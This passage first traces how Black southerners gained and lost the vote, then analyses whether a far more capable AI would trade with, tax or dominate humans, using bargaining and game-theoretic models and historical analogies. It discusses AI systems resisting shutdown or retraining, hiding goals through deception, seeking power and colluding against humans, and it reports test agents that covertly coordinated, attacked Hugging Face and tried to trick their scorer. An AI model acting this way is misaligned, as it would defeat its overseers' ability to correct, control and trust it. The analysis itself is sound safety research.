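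Many Republicans had opposed slavery for decades, and about 180,000 Black soldiers had fought for the Union. Yet between 1865 and 1867, white voters in Connecticut, Wisconsin, Minnesota, Kansas and Ohio refused to let Black men vote in their own states. Northern conviction alone therefore doesn't explain why Black men gained the vote in the South. The Republican Party also needed southern allies. Its candidate, Ulysses Grant, won the popular vote for president by about 300,000 in 1868, with the support of several hundred thousand Black voters.

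White southerners tried to undo the change by force. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups murdered Black voters and politicians. In 1871 Grant sent troops into South Carolina and broke the Klan there, which showed that the federal government could protect Black voters when it chose to. But northern support for this protection faded, and in 1877 the new president withdrew the soldiers protecting the last Republican governments in the South.

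Black men lost the vote gradually. Many still voted in the 1880s despite fraud and threats. Some white politicians still wanted their support, and where white politicians were divided, this competition could protect Black voters. In Virginia, a party called the Readjusters won power in 1879 with the help of Black voters and abolished the poll tax, a fee people had to pay to vote.

From 1890, southern states passed new constitutions and laws that made the exclusion official. They couldn't mention race, so they used poll taxes and literacy tests, which local officials could apply as strictly or loosely as they liked. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters before its new constitution of 1898 and about 5,000 two years later. The Fifteenth Amendment was still in force, but the Supreme Court let the new rules stand. In 1890 the House passed a bill to supervise federal elections, but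 the Senate dropped it. The Republicans had less reason to fight for the bill by then, because they could win national elections without the South.

Once Black southerners lost the vote, it was easier to take other things from them. White officials spent far less on Black schools than on white ones, and Black parents could no longer vote them out. Courts often drew jurors from voter lists, so all-white juries tried Black defendants. No Black southerner sat in Congress between 1901 and 1973.

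This history contradicts Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that an elite can't take back the vote. Black southerners had parties, elected officials and a constitutional right to vote, but they depended on the federal government to protect that right, and it lost interest. They couldn't protect it themselves because white southerners had more weapons and controlled the militias. Black people were a majority in Mississippi and South Carolina, and white politicians there wanted to exclude them partly because they feared what a Black majority would do with the vote. An elite that fears a group makes concessions only when repression looks like the worse option.

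Being needed didn't protect people's right to vote either. Landowners depended on Black workers, which gave them a reason to keep those workers on the land but no reason to let them influence taxes, schools or debt laws. Depending on people's labour can even be a motive to disenfranchise them, since they might use the vote to demand a larger share of what they produce.

Black and white southerners were citizens of the same country, spoke the same language and were mostly Protestants, often of the same denominations. This did not prevent the exclusion of Black voters. Many poor white men also lost the vote, although they shared both race and religion with the politicians who wrote the rules. In Louisiana, the number of registered white voters fell by about a quarter between 1896 and 1900.

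Shared nationality eventually helped Black Americans by giving them a claim under the Constitution and letting them move to northern states where they could vote. About six million left the South between 1910 and 1970, and politicians in close northern elections began to compete for their support. This competition and a mass protest movement in the South helped produce the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Act again allowed federal officials to register voters, and within about three years the share of Black adults registered in Mississippi rose from about 7% to about 60%.

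### Telling fear, need and conviction apart

Acemoglu and Robinson's best argument against conviction as the explanation is that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, but Sweden and Germany didn't become full democracies until the unrest at the end of the First World War. New ideas were therefore not enough by themselves. They may still have mattered, because an elite already unsure of its right to rule may be more willing to respond to unrest by extending the vote than by sending in soldiers.

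Petitions are just as hard to interpret. A member of Parliament who received a thousand signatures in 1831 might have changed his mind about justice, worried about the next election or wondered whether the signers would riot if he ignored them. The statistical studies also provide more evidence about how groups gained the vote than about how they lost it. Przeworski left out cases where governments restricted the franchise, and he excluded the United States because its states set different rules.

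The evidence that fear led those in power to extend the vote is strongest for working-class men in Europe, and the evidence that political competition did so is strongest for women who gained the vote after men. These two explanations probably account for most of the extensions discussed here. If so, a group that nobody fears and no faction needs has little protection beyond the convictions of those in power. How long such convictions last varies, since Britain maintained its patrols against the slave trade for about sixty years, while northern support for Black voters faded within about ten.

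Even in the British case, conviction worked through political pressure as well as through the consciences of the men in power. The captives at sea had no influence over Parliament, but the people who petitioned for them did. Politicians who cared little about slavery still had reason to listen, because some of those petitioners could vote and others could make trouble.

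## Working out whether a more powerful AI would take or trade

Strong groups have often spared weak ones because trading with them or taxing them was more profitable than robbing them. Several writers have asked whether an AI far more powerful than humanity would spare humans for the same reason. Most assume for the sake of argument that it would care nothing about people, since a kind AI wouldn't need a selfish reason to leave them alone.

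### Shared law and the waste of war

Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what machines will want. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he suggests that our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, and that killing an unexpected stranger on sight was probably their safest choice. Trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people who have little in common. They work with very little sympathy because each party can make commitments and check whether the other keeps them. An AI system would have to understand a deal and behave predictably, but it wouldn't otherwise need to share human values. Hanson adds that similar values can be a drawback, because rich machines that liked sea views would outbid people for them.

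Hanson compares living among vastly more capable machines to retiring abroad. A retired woman has no skills to sell, so the locals' views on family or religion matter little to her, as long as they respect her property. If they do, her savings can keep her comfortable while everyone around her grows far richer. He therefore wants machines to settle disputes with people under the same laws they use among themselves. He also wants people and machines to live among each other, so that many alliances include both.

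Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that war is wasteful whatever the two sides value. Economists' models usually assume that people care nothing about strangers, yet they don't predict constant robbery, because fighting destroys wealth and the attacker may lose. An AI system that wanted only paperclips could get rich legally and buy them. Barnett accepts that people might be easy to defeat, but replies that people that weak would pose no threat, so the system would gain little by defeating them. His exchange with Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, partly inspired a paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, according to *Will AI and humanity go to war*, which introduces the paper.

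### Who would enforce the law

Hanson expects legal and social incentives to restrain AI systems as they restrain people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that these incentives would still work if the systems held most of the hard power, meaning the ability to use force. The retired woman is safe because the police will act against anyone who robs her, but her title deeds would not protect her if the robbers controlled the police.

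Hanson also expects AI systems to have fairly human values, because companies will design them for roles that people now fill. Carlsmith replies that a system could fit into the economy without wanting what people want. He agrees that people often mistake harmless differences for dangerous ones, but points out that some differences are dangerous, such as a neighbour's liking for murder.

Barnett's critics raise a similar worry about property. People who control armed force have often seized the wealth of people who don't, and those who own a lot but produce little are especially vulnerable, as landlords were after communist revolutions. Either people or AI systems could be tempted to do the same. If AI systems owned 95% of the world's capital within a few years while people still ran the governments, those governments might tax it away or confiscate it. AI systems that expected this would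 have a reason to seize power first.

Barnett answers that AI systems would develop within existing institutions, whereas European colonisers and the peoples they conquered had separate legal systems and little shared history. Shared institutions might give people some protection. But Black southerners lived under the same constitution as the white politicians who took away their vote, and it protected them only while the federal government was willing to enforce it.

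War can also be wasteful and still be worth fighting if the winner gains enough. Suppose an AI system could capture most of the sun's energy for a billion years, and rebuilding after a war on Earth would delay it by fifty years. It would lose one part in 20 million of what it stood to gain. Fearon's model implies that some deal would still be better for both sides than war. But people could insist on no more than they expected to get by fighting, which would be almost nothing if they were nearly certain to lose.

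Such a system would also give up very little by sparing people, so even a slight concern for them might be enough to make it do so. Barnett can't rely on that concern, though, because the argument is supposed to work whatever the system values.

### Four games about zinc

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips, gives human welfare no weight and needs zinc that people own. He analyses four games that give people progressively less protection.

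In the first game, people can still punish the AI. The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people choose whether to tolerate the theft or take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as cutting the AI's electricity or computing power. Thompson solves the game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would lose 80 by tolerating the theft and 30 by punishing it. They would punish it, and the AI can foresee this. It would gain 20 by buying and lose 50 by stealing, so it buys. If people would lose 90 by punishing the theft, they would tolerate it, and the AI would steal.

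The AI therefore obeys the law only when people would lose less by enforcing it than by allowing the theft. Thompson accepts that humanity might tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI could then steal a little at a time, keeping each theft too small to be worth punishing.

In the second game, the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, but equally strong AIs control the areas nearby. People can move some of their production to a rival, which might take less because it has little use for zinc or is more benevolent. If the local AI takes everything, people leave for good, so it may do better to take only part. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It breaks down if the AIs collude or if people can't leave, as happened to Russian peasants once the state helped landlords recover runaways.

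In the third game, people have nowhere to go, which puts the AI in the position of Olson's stationary bandit. If it takes everything, people have little reason to keep producing, so it may prefer to tax them.

The same condition decides whether the AI holds back in the second and third games. Let *S* be what it gets this year by taking everything, *T* what it gets each year by taking part, and *s* what it gets each year after it has once taken everything. Its discount factor, *δ*, is the value it puts now on receiving one unit of zinc a year from now. It holds back if

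*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right side is the extra zinc the AI gets now by taking everything. The left side measures the output it would lose later.

### What patience can and can't do

This example is not Thompson's. Suppose an AI can either take 100 once and get nothing afterwards, or take 40 every year. It strictly prefers the 40 a year only if its discount factor exceeds 0.6. Now suppose that, after taking everything, it could use the same resources to earn 60 a year without humans. The table shows what each choice is worth to it today.

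| Discount factor | Take 100 once | Take 40 every year | Take 100, then earn 60 a year without humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 400 | 640 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4,000 | 6,040 |

In the last column, patience no longer protects people, because an AI that can do better without them gains more from getting rid of them the more it cares about the future. Thompson rules this case out by assuming that *T* is larger than *s*, meaning that taxing people always brings in more than the AI could get after robbing them. Even if the AI would earn less without people than by taxing them, that income gives it less reason to hold back. If it could earn 30 a year this way, it would tax people only if its discount factor were at least about 0.86.

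Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be very patient, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. He warns against giving AI systems only short-term goals, because he thinks a powerful system with such goals would immediately take whatever it could. Supporters of this proposal hope it would make AI systems safer by making them less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown.

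However, an AI that could last a long time wouldn't necessarily be patient. If it expected a newer model to replace it next year, or people to regain control, it would have the same reason to hurry as one of Olson's rulers who expected to lose power soon.

Patience can also make an AI more likely to replace the people it taxes, a danger that Thompson's model leaves out. Suppose an AI collects 40 a year in tax and could spend 200 on machines that would bring in 60 a year instead, using the land and energy that people now use. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 20 a year is worth 180 today, which is less than the machines cost, so the AI keeps taxing people. At 0.99, the extra income is worth 1,980, so it builds the machines.

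### Paying in advance

In Thompson's fourth game, the AI has no long-term stake. It has only one chance to take zinc from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same supply. Thompson borrows the solution from Leeson's account of African producers who traded on credit. People produce only enough for themselves, so there is almost nothing to steal, and they offer to make more if the AI pays first.

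Whether the AI pays in advance depends on how much less it values zinc that arrives later. Suppose that, in today's terms, it would gain 50 by trading if the zinc arrived at once, and 40 by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if it values future zinc at least 80% as much as zinc it has now. People keep their side of the deal because the AI would otherwise come back and take what little they have.

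Withholding production didn't work against the Congo Free State, which could force people to gather rubber. A superintelligent AI could presumably do the same, but it can't in Thompson's fourth game. In his conclusion, he argues that an AI with a lasting stake would feed, educate and provide healthcare for enslaved people if this increased their output over time. He thinks its self-interest would at least protect them from pointless cruelty. That protection depends on the AI being patient enough, and it doesn't cover cruelty that increases output.

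Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose believable sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is too impatient to care about what they will produce later. But he mostly assumes that people are worth more to the AI than whatever could replace them, which the table includes as a separate condition.

Thompson gives a reason to doubt that a strong AI would destroy people, but his more hopeful results still describe a good deal of domination. In the third game, an AI that nobody can resist takes as much as it can without discouraging people from working, and people have no choices left to make.

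Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal from them, but its own projects might ruin their environment. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage if they could define and enforce the deal cheaply enough. But it is hard to see what they would pay with, since an AI that needs nothing from them would have little use for a bribe and could take anything they offered that it did want.

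### Horses and ants

Thompson expects people to remain useful mainly because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can spend an hour making zinc worth 100 or designing machines worth 1,000. A person can make zinc worth 10 an hour and can't design the machines. Ten hours of human work then save the AI an hour of making zinc, which it can spend designing machines worth 1,000.

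This calculation leaves out what the person needs to stay alive. If the land and energy that feed her would bring the AI more than her work does, it is better off without her. Hanson mentions that something like this happened to horses when cars replaced them, because most horses' work was no longer worth the expense of keeping them. The AI might also be able to run more copies of itself, so that making zinc would take no time away from designing machines.

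People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023) thinks they misunderstand why. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue to a crack in a wall, and people couldn't get most of this by force. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, and guesses that $5 a day would be enough to hire it. If the colony worked as fast as meat ants strip a carcass, it could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, where a human cleaner would charge around $35 an hour.

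People don't hire ants, she argues, because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would pay. An AI could talk to people, so comparing people to ants fails in the most important respect. Even a crude exchange would help, because if people could tell the ants in a kitchen to leave or die, they could avoid the trouble of killing them.

Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans, because machines may be able to do everything people can. She adds that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. Her kitchen example is less comforting if people are in the ants' position, because a stronger party that can talk to a weaker one may use that ability to tell it to leave, as the United States government told the Cherokee.

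She has also considered when a powerful machine would gain more by killing someone than by trading with them. At first glance, it would kill if the person's property, minus the resources needed to seize it, were worth more to the machine than anything they might produce with it. If the owner's land and tools were worth 100 to the machine, seizing them would use up 10 and the owner's future work would bring it 60, the machine would gain 90 by killing and 60 by trading. Machines that could make better use of the land would value it more, so the gain from killing would rise as machines improved.

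But that calculation involves only one machine and one person. When there are many machines, law can change the result, because it commits a large group to side with anyone under attack. A few machines that robbed a person would then have to face all the others. To rob her safely, they would have to persuade members with most of the group's power to abandon the law at the same moment, and anyone they approached could report them. A machine that joined in would also help set a precedent for robbing minorities, and might be in the next minority to be robbed.

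People could be powerless and still be safe if enough powerful machines had their own reasons to keep the law, even if those machines felt no sympathy for people. This partly answers Carlsmith. The protection is weaker when a few machines hold most of the power, because a small group can more easily agree to break the law.

The fear of being robbed next is also a weaker restraint when there is an obvious place for the robbery to stop. If machines agreed to rob only humans, no machine would have to fear being next. Similarly, among the foragers Boehm described, men united against bullies but had less reason to help a woman whose husband threatened her. Potential victims would be harder to separate from everyone else in a world with many kinds of machine, and perhaps with people who were partly machine. How likely machines are to take sides in this way is a separate question.

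### Why people might attack first

In Thompson's games, people mostly react to what the AI does. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider what people would do if they expected trouble from AI. The systems they have in mind are about as capable as humans, have goals that conflict with human ones, and can plan around what people will do.

Under present law, a more powerful AI would be the property of the company that made it. The company would want to shut it down or reprogram it even if its goals were only partly wrong, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. The AI would have a strong reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals once someone has switched it off or changed them. Its resistance would alarm the company, and probably the government, and they would try harder to shut it down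 or reprogram it.

Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each pair is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
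| Humans attack | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 7 by attacking and 5 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 2 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Humans get more by attacking in both cases, so they attack. The AI faces the same choice and attacks too, so each side gets 2 when both could have had 5 by holding back.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* describes the same trap from the AI's side. A system without legal freedoms is at the mercy of whoever controls it, which gives it a reason to pretend that it shares their goals, and perhaps to act before they find out that it doesn't. This is domination as capacity, with humans as the stronger party, and it endangers the humans too.

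### Contracts for machines

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish AI systems wouldn't solve the problem, because a system that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose. They say a legal right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew more capable, and it would help them only by making humans correspondingly worse off.

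Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. Humans and AIs couldn't sign an enforceable contract not to destroy each other, because a destroyed victim couldn't sue. But they could make billions of ordinary deals. For example, people might provide computing power that an AI wanted for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would protect it from theft and injury. Salib and Goldstein think it probably wouldn't need the vote.

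Suppose these deals would eventually be worth an extra 10 to each side, but only if neither attacked. Peace would then be worth 15 to each, more than the 7 either could get by attacking a peaceful opponent. The AI would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it.

Trade on these terms would end the prisoner's dilemma, but it wouldn't make peace certain. A side that expected an attack would still get 2 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Each side would need good reason to believe that the other preferred trade and that trade would stay valuable. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to sell for longer than many expect, first because they will still be better at some tasks and later because of comparative advantage. In Germany, persecution of Jews rose where Christians had begun to compete with Jewish moneylenders, which suggests that people could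 be in danger once they no longer have something to sell.

Enforcement is also a problem. A court can make a corporation pay its debts because the corporation can't defeat the police. An AI that grew rich and powerful enough to ignore the court would keep its contracts only when it wanted to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the worry that AI systems would use their new rights to gain power. They reply that if the rights made any difference, it would more likely be to reduce the danger. This is most plausible while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, and the proposal could help people get through that period without a war. It offers less protection once the AI no longer needs either the court or the trade.

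Someone would also have to decide which AI systems qualified for property rights. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi says it wouldn't make sense to include current systems such as Claude Opus 4.5, and he would reserve the rights for systems whose desires stay fairly consistent across situations. Those systems could refuse work, earn wages, and own land, stocks and bonds. Companies may see little reason to build them. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses whether building them could be profitable, since a company that spent billions on a system might get little back if the system could then leave or charge for its work.

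### How bargaining could break down

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's model to ask whether AI systems with roughly human abilities would reach a settlement with people. He thinks three common causes of war would be unusually strong.

Disagreement about who would win can leave no division that both sides would accept. Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreement between people and AI systems. People can learn little about how a system would fight from its score on a multiple-choice test, and even its designers can't fully explain how it reaches its decisions. People and AI systems have never fought a war, so neither side has an earlier one to learn from. Each side would also have reason to bluff. Some people may assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain.

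Another cause is the commitment problem that arises when one side is getting stronger. AI abilities could grow quickly as companies add computing power and data, jump without warning, or speed up as AI systems improve AI. Some of the most obvious deals would also change the balance of power. Letting a system improve itself would make it harder to resist later, while people would gain power over the system if it accepted an off-switch. Goldstein sees no easy compromise, because even partial permission to self-improve would shift some power to the AI.

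The third cause could make a war worse once it began. Countries at war have sometimes spared cities or avoided poison gas because each side expected the other to observe the same limit. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who called such obvious limits focal points. AI systems might have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return. Their data centres might be inside human cities, and biological weapons wouldn't hurt them.

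He illustrates the choice with a game in which both sides get 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If one side fights without limits and the other holds back, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same. Without familiar limits, both sides may lack that confidence.

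Barnett's side can reply to at least the first of these. People already misjudge their enemies and bluff, yet most countries are at peace most of the time, and it isn't obvious why replacing one confused party with a better-informed one should make war more likely. Goldstein's best answer is that countries have had centuries to learn about each other, while people and AI systems would start with no such experience.

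Goldstein also says the model doesn't apply to AI systems dramatically stronger than people, any more than it applies to a person who steps on an anthill, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. Bargaining theory is therefore most useful for the period before superintelligence, when people could still do serious damage and might be tempted to act while they could.

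His suggested remedies include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, expanding trade and designing AI systems to resemble people. The last could backfire because such systems might be easier to understand but might also want the same things as people. Spolaore and Wacziarg found that closely related countries fought each other more.

Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. Hanson would rather have people and machines live together under the same laws, so that quarrels don't divide them into two camps. A border could help to limit a war that had already started, but it would also make the division between humans and machines clear to every machine.

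## Deciding which historical patterns carry over to AI

No AI system stronger than humanity has existed, so anyone predicting how one would behave has to reason from other cases. The usual comparisons are to how strong groups of people have treated weaker ones, how humans treat other animals, and how invasive species displace native ones.

### Conquered peoples, gorillas and weeds

Relations between human groups are by far the best documented. Like two peoples, humans and AI systems could talk, trade, and make and break agreements. If this comparison holds, domination is a common outcome but not a certain one. The weaker side does best when the stronger one needs its work, fears its allies or has to answer to people who object. But the stronger side in these cases was always made up of humans, who needed food and sleep, died within a few decades and often wanted workers, which gave the weak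 some hold over them. An AI system might have none of these limits.

Some writers therefore compare AI to a new species. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* argues in three steps. First, when humans and other animals want the same land, humans usually get it because of their superior cognitive abilities. Second, if another "species" with abilities superior to humans' appears, humans will lose control of the future. Third, AI will be that species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, since the survival of gorillas now depends largely on what humans decide. Carlsmith uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, though he calls it "very far from airtight logic."

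One objection is that intelligence and dominance don't generally go together in animals. Elephants, for example, are much more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them. This example is weak because elephants want nothing that moths have, so it has the same fault as counting pairs of peoples that never competed. A better objection is that human dominance may come less from individual brains than from the ability to communicate and to store knowledge in writing and tools. A person who grew up alone in a forest would be little danger to gorillas. But language models learn from the same store of knowledge, and one copy can pass a discovery to thousands of others, so this objection is less reassuring than it first seems.

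In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. According to the essay, one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and AI does none of these at present.

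The plants show that causing an extinction doesn't take superior intelligence or hostile aims. They are poor reassurance about AI, because an AI system that changed the environment for its own projects could also kill people without treating them as enemies.

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, list a different objection: powerful countries today may control weaker ones but don't wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually gained independence. This is a fair reason to doubt that a stronger party will exterminate a weaker one, but less reason to doubt that it will dominate, since colonial domination often lasted for generations. Independence also came mainly to colonised peoples who were still the majority in their own countries. Aboriginal Australians, who had become a minority, never regained theirs.

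Bengio and colleagues think invasive species may be a better comparison than predators and prey. A predator occupies a different niche from its prey and needs the prey to survive, whereas companies are designing AI to do what humans do, which puts it in the human niche. When a newcomer has large advantages in the same niche, the native species tends to end up with a smaller role, if it survives at all, even when the newcomer doesn't attack it. If the comparison holds, AI will displace people whether or not it ever fights them.

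Comparing AI to invasive species has the same weakness as relying on a list of conquests, because both select cases by their outcome. Biologists usually call a species invasive only once it has spread and done harm, and most species that people carry to new places never do. An invasive weed also grows without anyone's help, while AI systems need power stations and chip factories that people run.

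None of these comparisons is close enough for us to use its base rate. A historical pattern should carry over only if its causes would also be present with AI, so we need to consider each difference separately.

### The weaker side builds the stronger one

People have some say in what AI systems want, whereas the Aztecs had none in what Cortés wanted. Companies choose the training data, reward some kinds of behaviour and can withdraw a system that misbehaves, all while people are still the stronger side. If this works, humanity will live alongside powerful AI systems that care about its welfare, which no weak people in history could arrange for itself.

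Bengio and colleagues describe two ways an AI system could come to act as its developers didn't intend. In goal misspecification, the developers state a goal that allows behaviour they never intended. In goal misgeneralisation, the system behaves well throughout training and testing but has learned a different goal that shows only in new circumstances. Suppose a company trains a system to satisfy customers, and the system instead learns to get high scores on the customer survey. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until the system can alter the survey results. Gaining power puts a system in new circumstances, so a goal that looked harmless before could become dangerous.

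Testing may not reveal a system's goals, because the system may hide them. Bengio and colleagues cite several cases in which AI systems have used deception to reach a goal. Good behaviour from a weak party is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is stronger. For years, Athens let Melos refuse its demand for tribute, until Athens had troops to spare.

AI developers compete with each other. Profit and national security push companies and governments to build more capable systems quickly, and Bengio and colleagues think they are doing so without enough attention to the risks. Building AI gives people an advantage that the conquered peoples of the past didn't have, but it protects them only if they can find out what they have built and are willing to wait until they know.

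### Learning from human writing

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing. People then rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that this process gives a model human values along with facts. He therefore denies that such systems fit the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If he is right, AI will be much less alien to people than people are to gorillas.

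If AI systems had values similar to ours, that would be only moderately reassuring, because similar values haven't kept human groups from fighting. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI can also learn deception and the pursuit of self-interest from human text. That text includes pamphlets defending the slave trade as well as petitions against it. A system that only imitated people could still become dangerous, because it could run many copies of itself and exchange information much faster than people can.

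For the weaker side, it matters more whether the stronger side thinks the weaker side's welfare counts. People have an unusual advantage here. The Spaniards who went to Mexico hadn't grown up reading Aztec books, whereas nearly everything a model is trained on was written by humans. Most of that writing reflects the belief that human lives matter, even if some of it excludes particular humans.

Heylighen says that current systems have "acquired preferences" instead of inherent values, and that these preferences don't persist outside interactions with users the way biological values do. He gives this as one reason AI has no aims of its own. But it is also a reason to rely less on a model's kindness, which might not last in conditions very different from its training.

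### Seeking power without an instinct for it

Humans want power partly because of how they evolved. Heylighen explains that natural selection eliminated organisms that failed to sustain themselves. Organisms had to compete for food and mates, so social animals formed dominance hierarchies in which the strongest got the first share. He traces the human appetite for wealth, status and conquest to the same evolutionary pressures.

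Language models have a different history. They produce answers for other people and would do nothing to restore their electricity if it failed. Developers keep the models that users find useful, which favours submissive systems over dominant ones. Heylighen, citing Boudry and Friederich (2025), argues that neither this selection nor the training methods would produce a desire for power. He worries more that models will flatter users and encourage users' delusions.

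If domination in the past came from evolved motives, some of the historical evidence shouldn't carry over to AI. The despots Betzig studied used their power to have more wives and children, and an AI system has no such motive. It also wouldn't necessarily feel insulted by disobedience or enjoy having servants. But people who hold back from abusing power do so partly out of guilt and sympathy, which also evolved, and a system without evolved motives might lack those too.

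The main reason to expect AI to seek power is that resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal. This argument, called instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on any instinct.

Heylighen objects that no physical computer could work out which actions best serve an overall goal, because the number of possible consequences explodes as different factors interact. This is a good argument against a machine finding the perfect plan, but a weaker one against it finding a plan that works well enough, which Bengio and colleagues note is all an agent needs. Human dictators have gained power without being able to calculate all the consequences of their actions.

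Competition could also change what developers select for. Customers may want a system that agrees with them, but they may also pay more for one that finishes long projects without supervision. Bengio and colleagues think that competition between companies and between countries already favours more autonomous systems. AI systems lack the evolved drive for dominance that is one cause of human tyranny, but they could still endanger people who obstruct their other goals.

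### Whether AI systems would take the same side

The outcome depends heavily on whether AI systems would act together. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one reader accepts that a powerful, unified agent that cared nothing for human welfare would plausibly try to take control of humanity, but finds the outcome hard to predict if the agent isn't unified or isn't wholly indifferent to people.

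Matthew Barnett, developing a point of Hanson's, expects AI systems to be divided among themselves. He says that clever people could presumably defeat everybody else if they all joined forces, but they don't try because they don't think of themselves as a side. They have different aims, and a war against the less clever would serve few of them. He expects future struggles for power to divide people and machines along lines other than human versus AI.

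According to a reply in the forum discussion *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, AI systems wouldn't have to agree on much to pick the same victim. European colonisers joined forces against native peoples even while at war with each other. If AI systems differed more from humans than from each other, allying against humans would be the obvious choice.

For AI systems seeking wealth, people are the best target as long as people own a great deal and can't defend it. Suppose people own half the world's wealth, and twenty equally strong AI systems own 2.5% each. If the systems divide up what people own, each gains another 2.5% and doubles its wealth. If nineteen rob the twentieth instead, each gains only about 0.13%, and the twentieth can fight back.

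But the example leaves out any allies people might have. Most of the army that took Tenochtitlán was native, because Cortés could recruit peoples who resented the Aztecs. An AI system that was losing out to its rivals might likewise side with humans, and some humans would probably side with an AI system.

Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an improved AI would threaten the original just as an AI smarter than humans would threaten humans, so most systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. If he is right, an existing system and the people around it might have a common interest in preventing a stronger successor. But this depends on the system caring about its own survival. A system that cared only about some result in the world might be willing to hand over to a successor with the same aim.

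### What OpenAI's agents did together

An accident in July 2026 provided evidence about coordination between AIs. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

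OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at the company for six days on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents were trying to cheat on the test. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

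The agents cooperated far more readily than people in a similar position might have. Workers often free-ride, letting others take the risks of a strike while hoping to share the gains. Henry (2026), in *Sacrifice Rational*, a blog post about the investigation, says METR looked for free-riding and didn't find it. Most agents shared what they knew even when this didn't help with their own tasks. Some ended their own runs early so that others could learn how the scorer responded, sometimes after other agents had pressed them to.

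They also developed a hierarchy. According to Shivam, one agent gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The investigators sampled the records of 30 agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent.

This counts against Barnett's expectation in one important case. Most of these agents were copies of one model. According to Greenblatt's summary, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Clever people have different parents, jobs and loyalties, but the copies had the same training and closely related tasks, which made them more alike than the members of any human class. The agents' cooperation is therefore weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies, with different aims, would also cooperate.

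The agents also didn't all agree. According to readers' comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation*, one agent recognised the activity was malicious and refused to join, and another, which had helped start the attack, vetoed a plan to trick people into giving access.

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (November 2026) describes agents that gave up their own chances of success to benefit the others, but it isn't clear why they did so. In the Arabic edition, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University offers three hypotheses. Training may have made the agents so agreeable that they gave in to repeated requests. They may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing. Or their training may have rewarded groups for reaching a common goal. He warns against assuming that the agents felt real solidarity.

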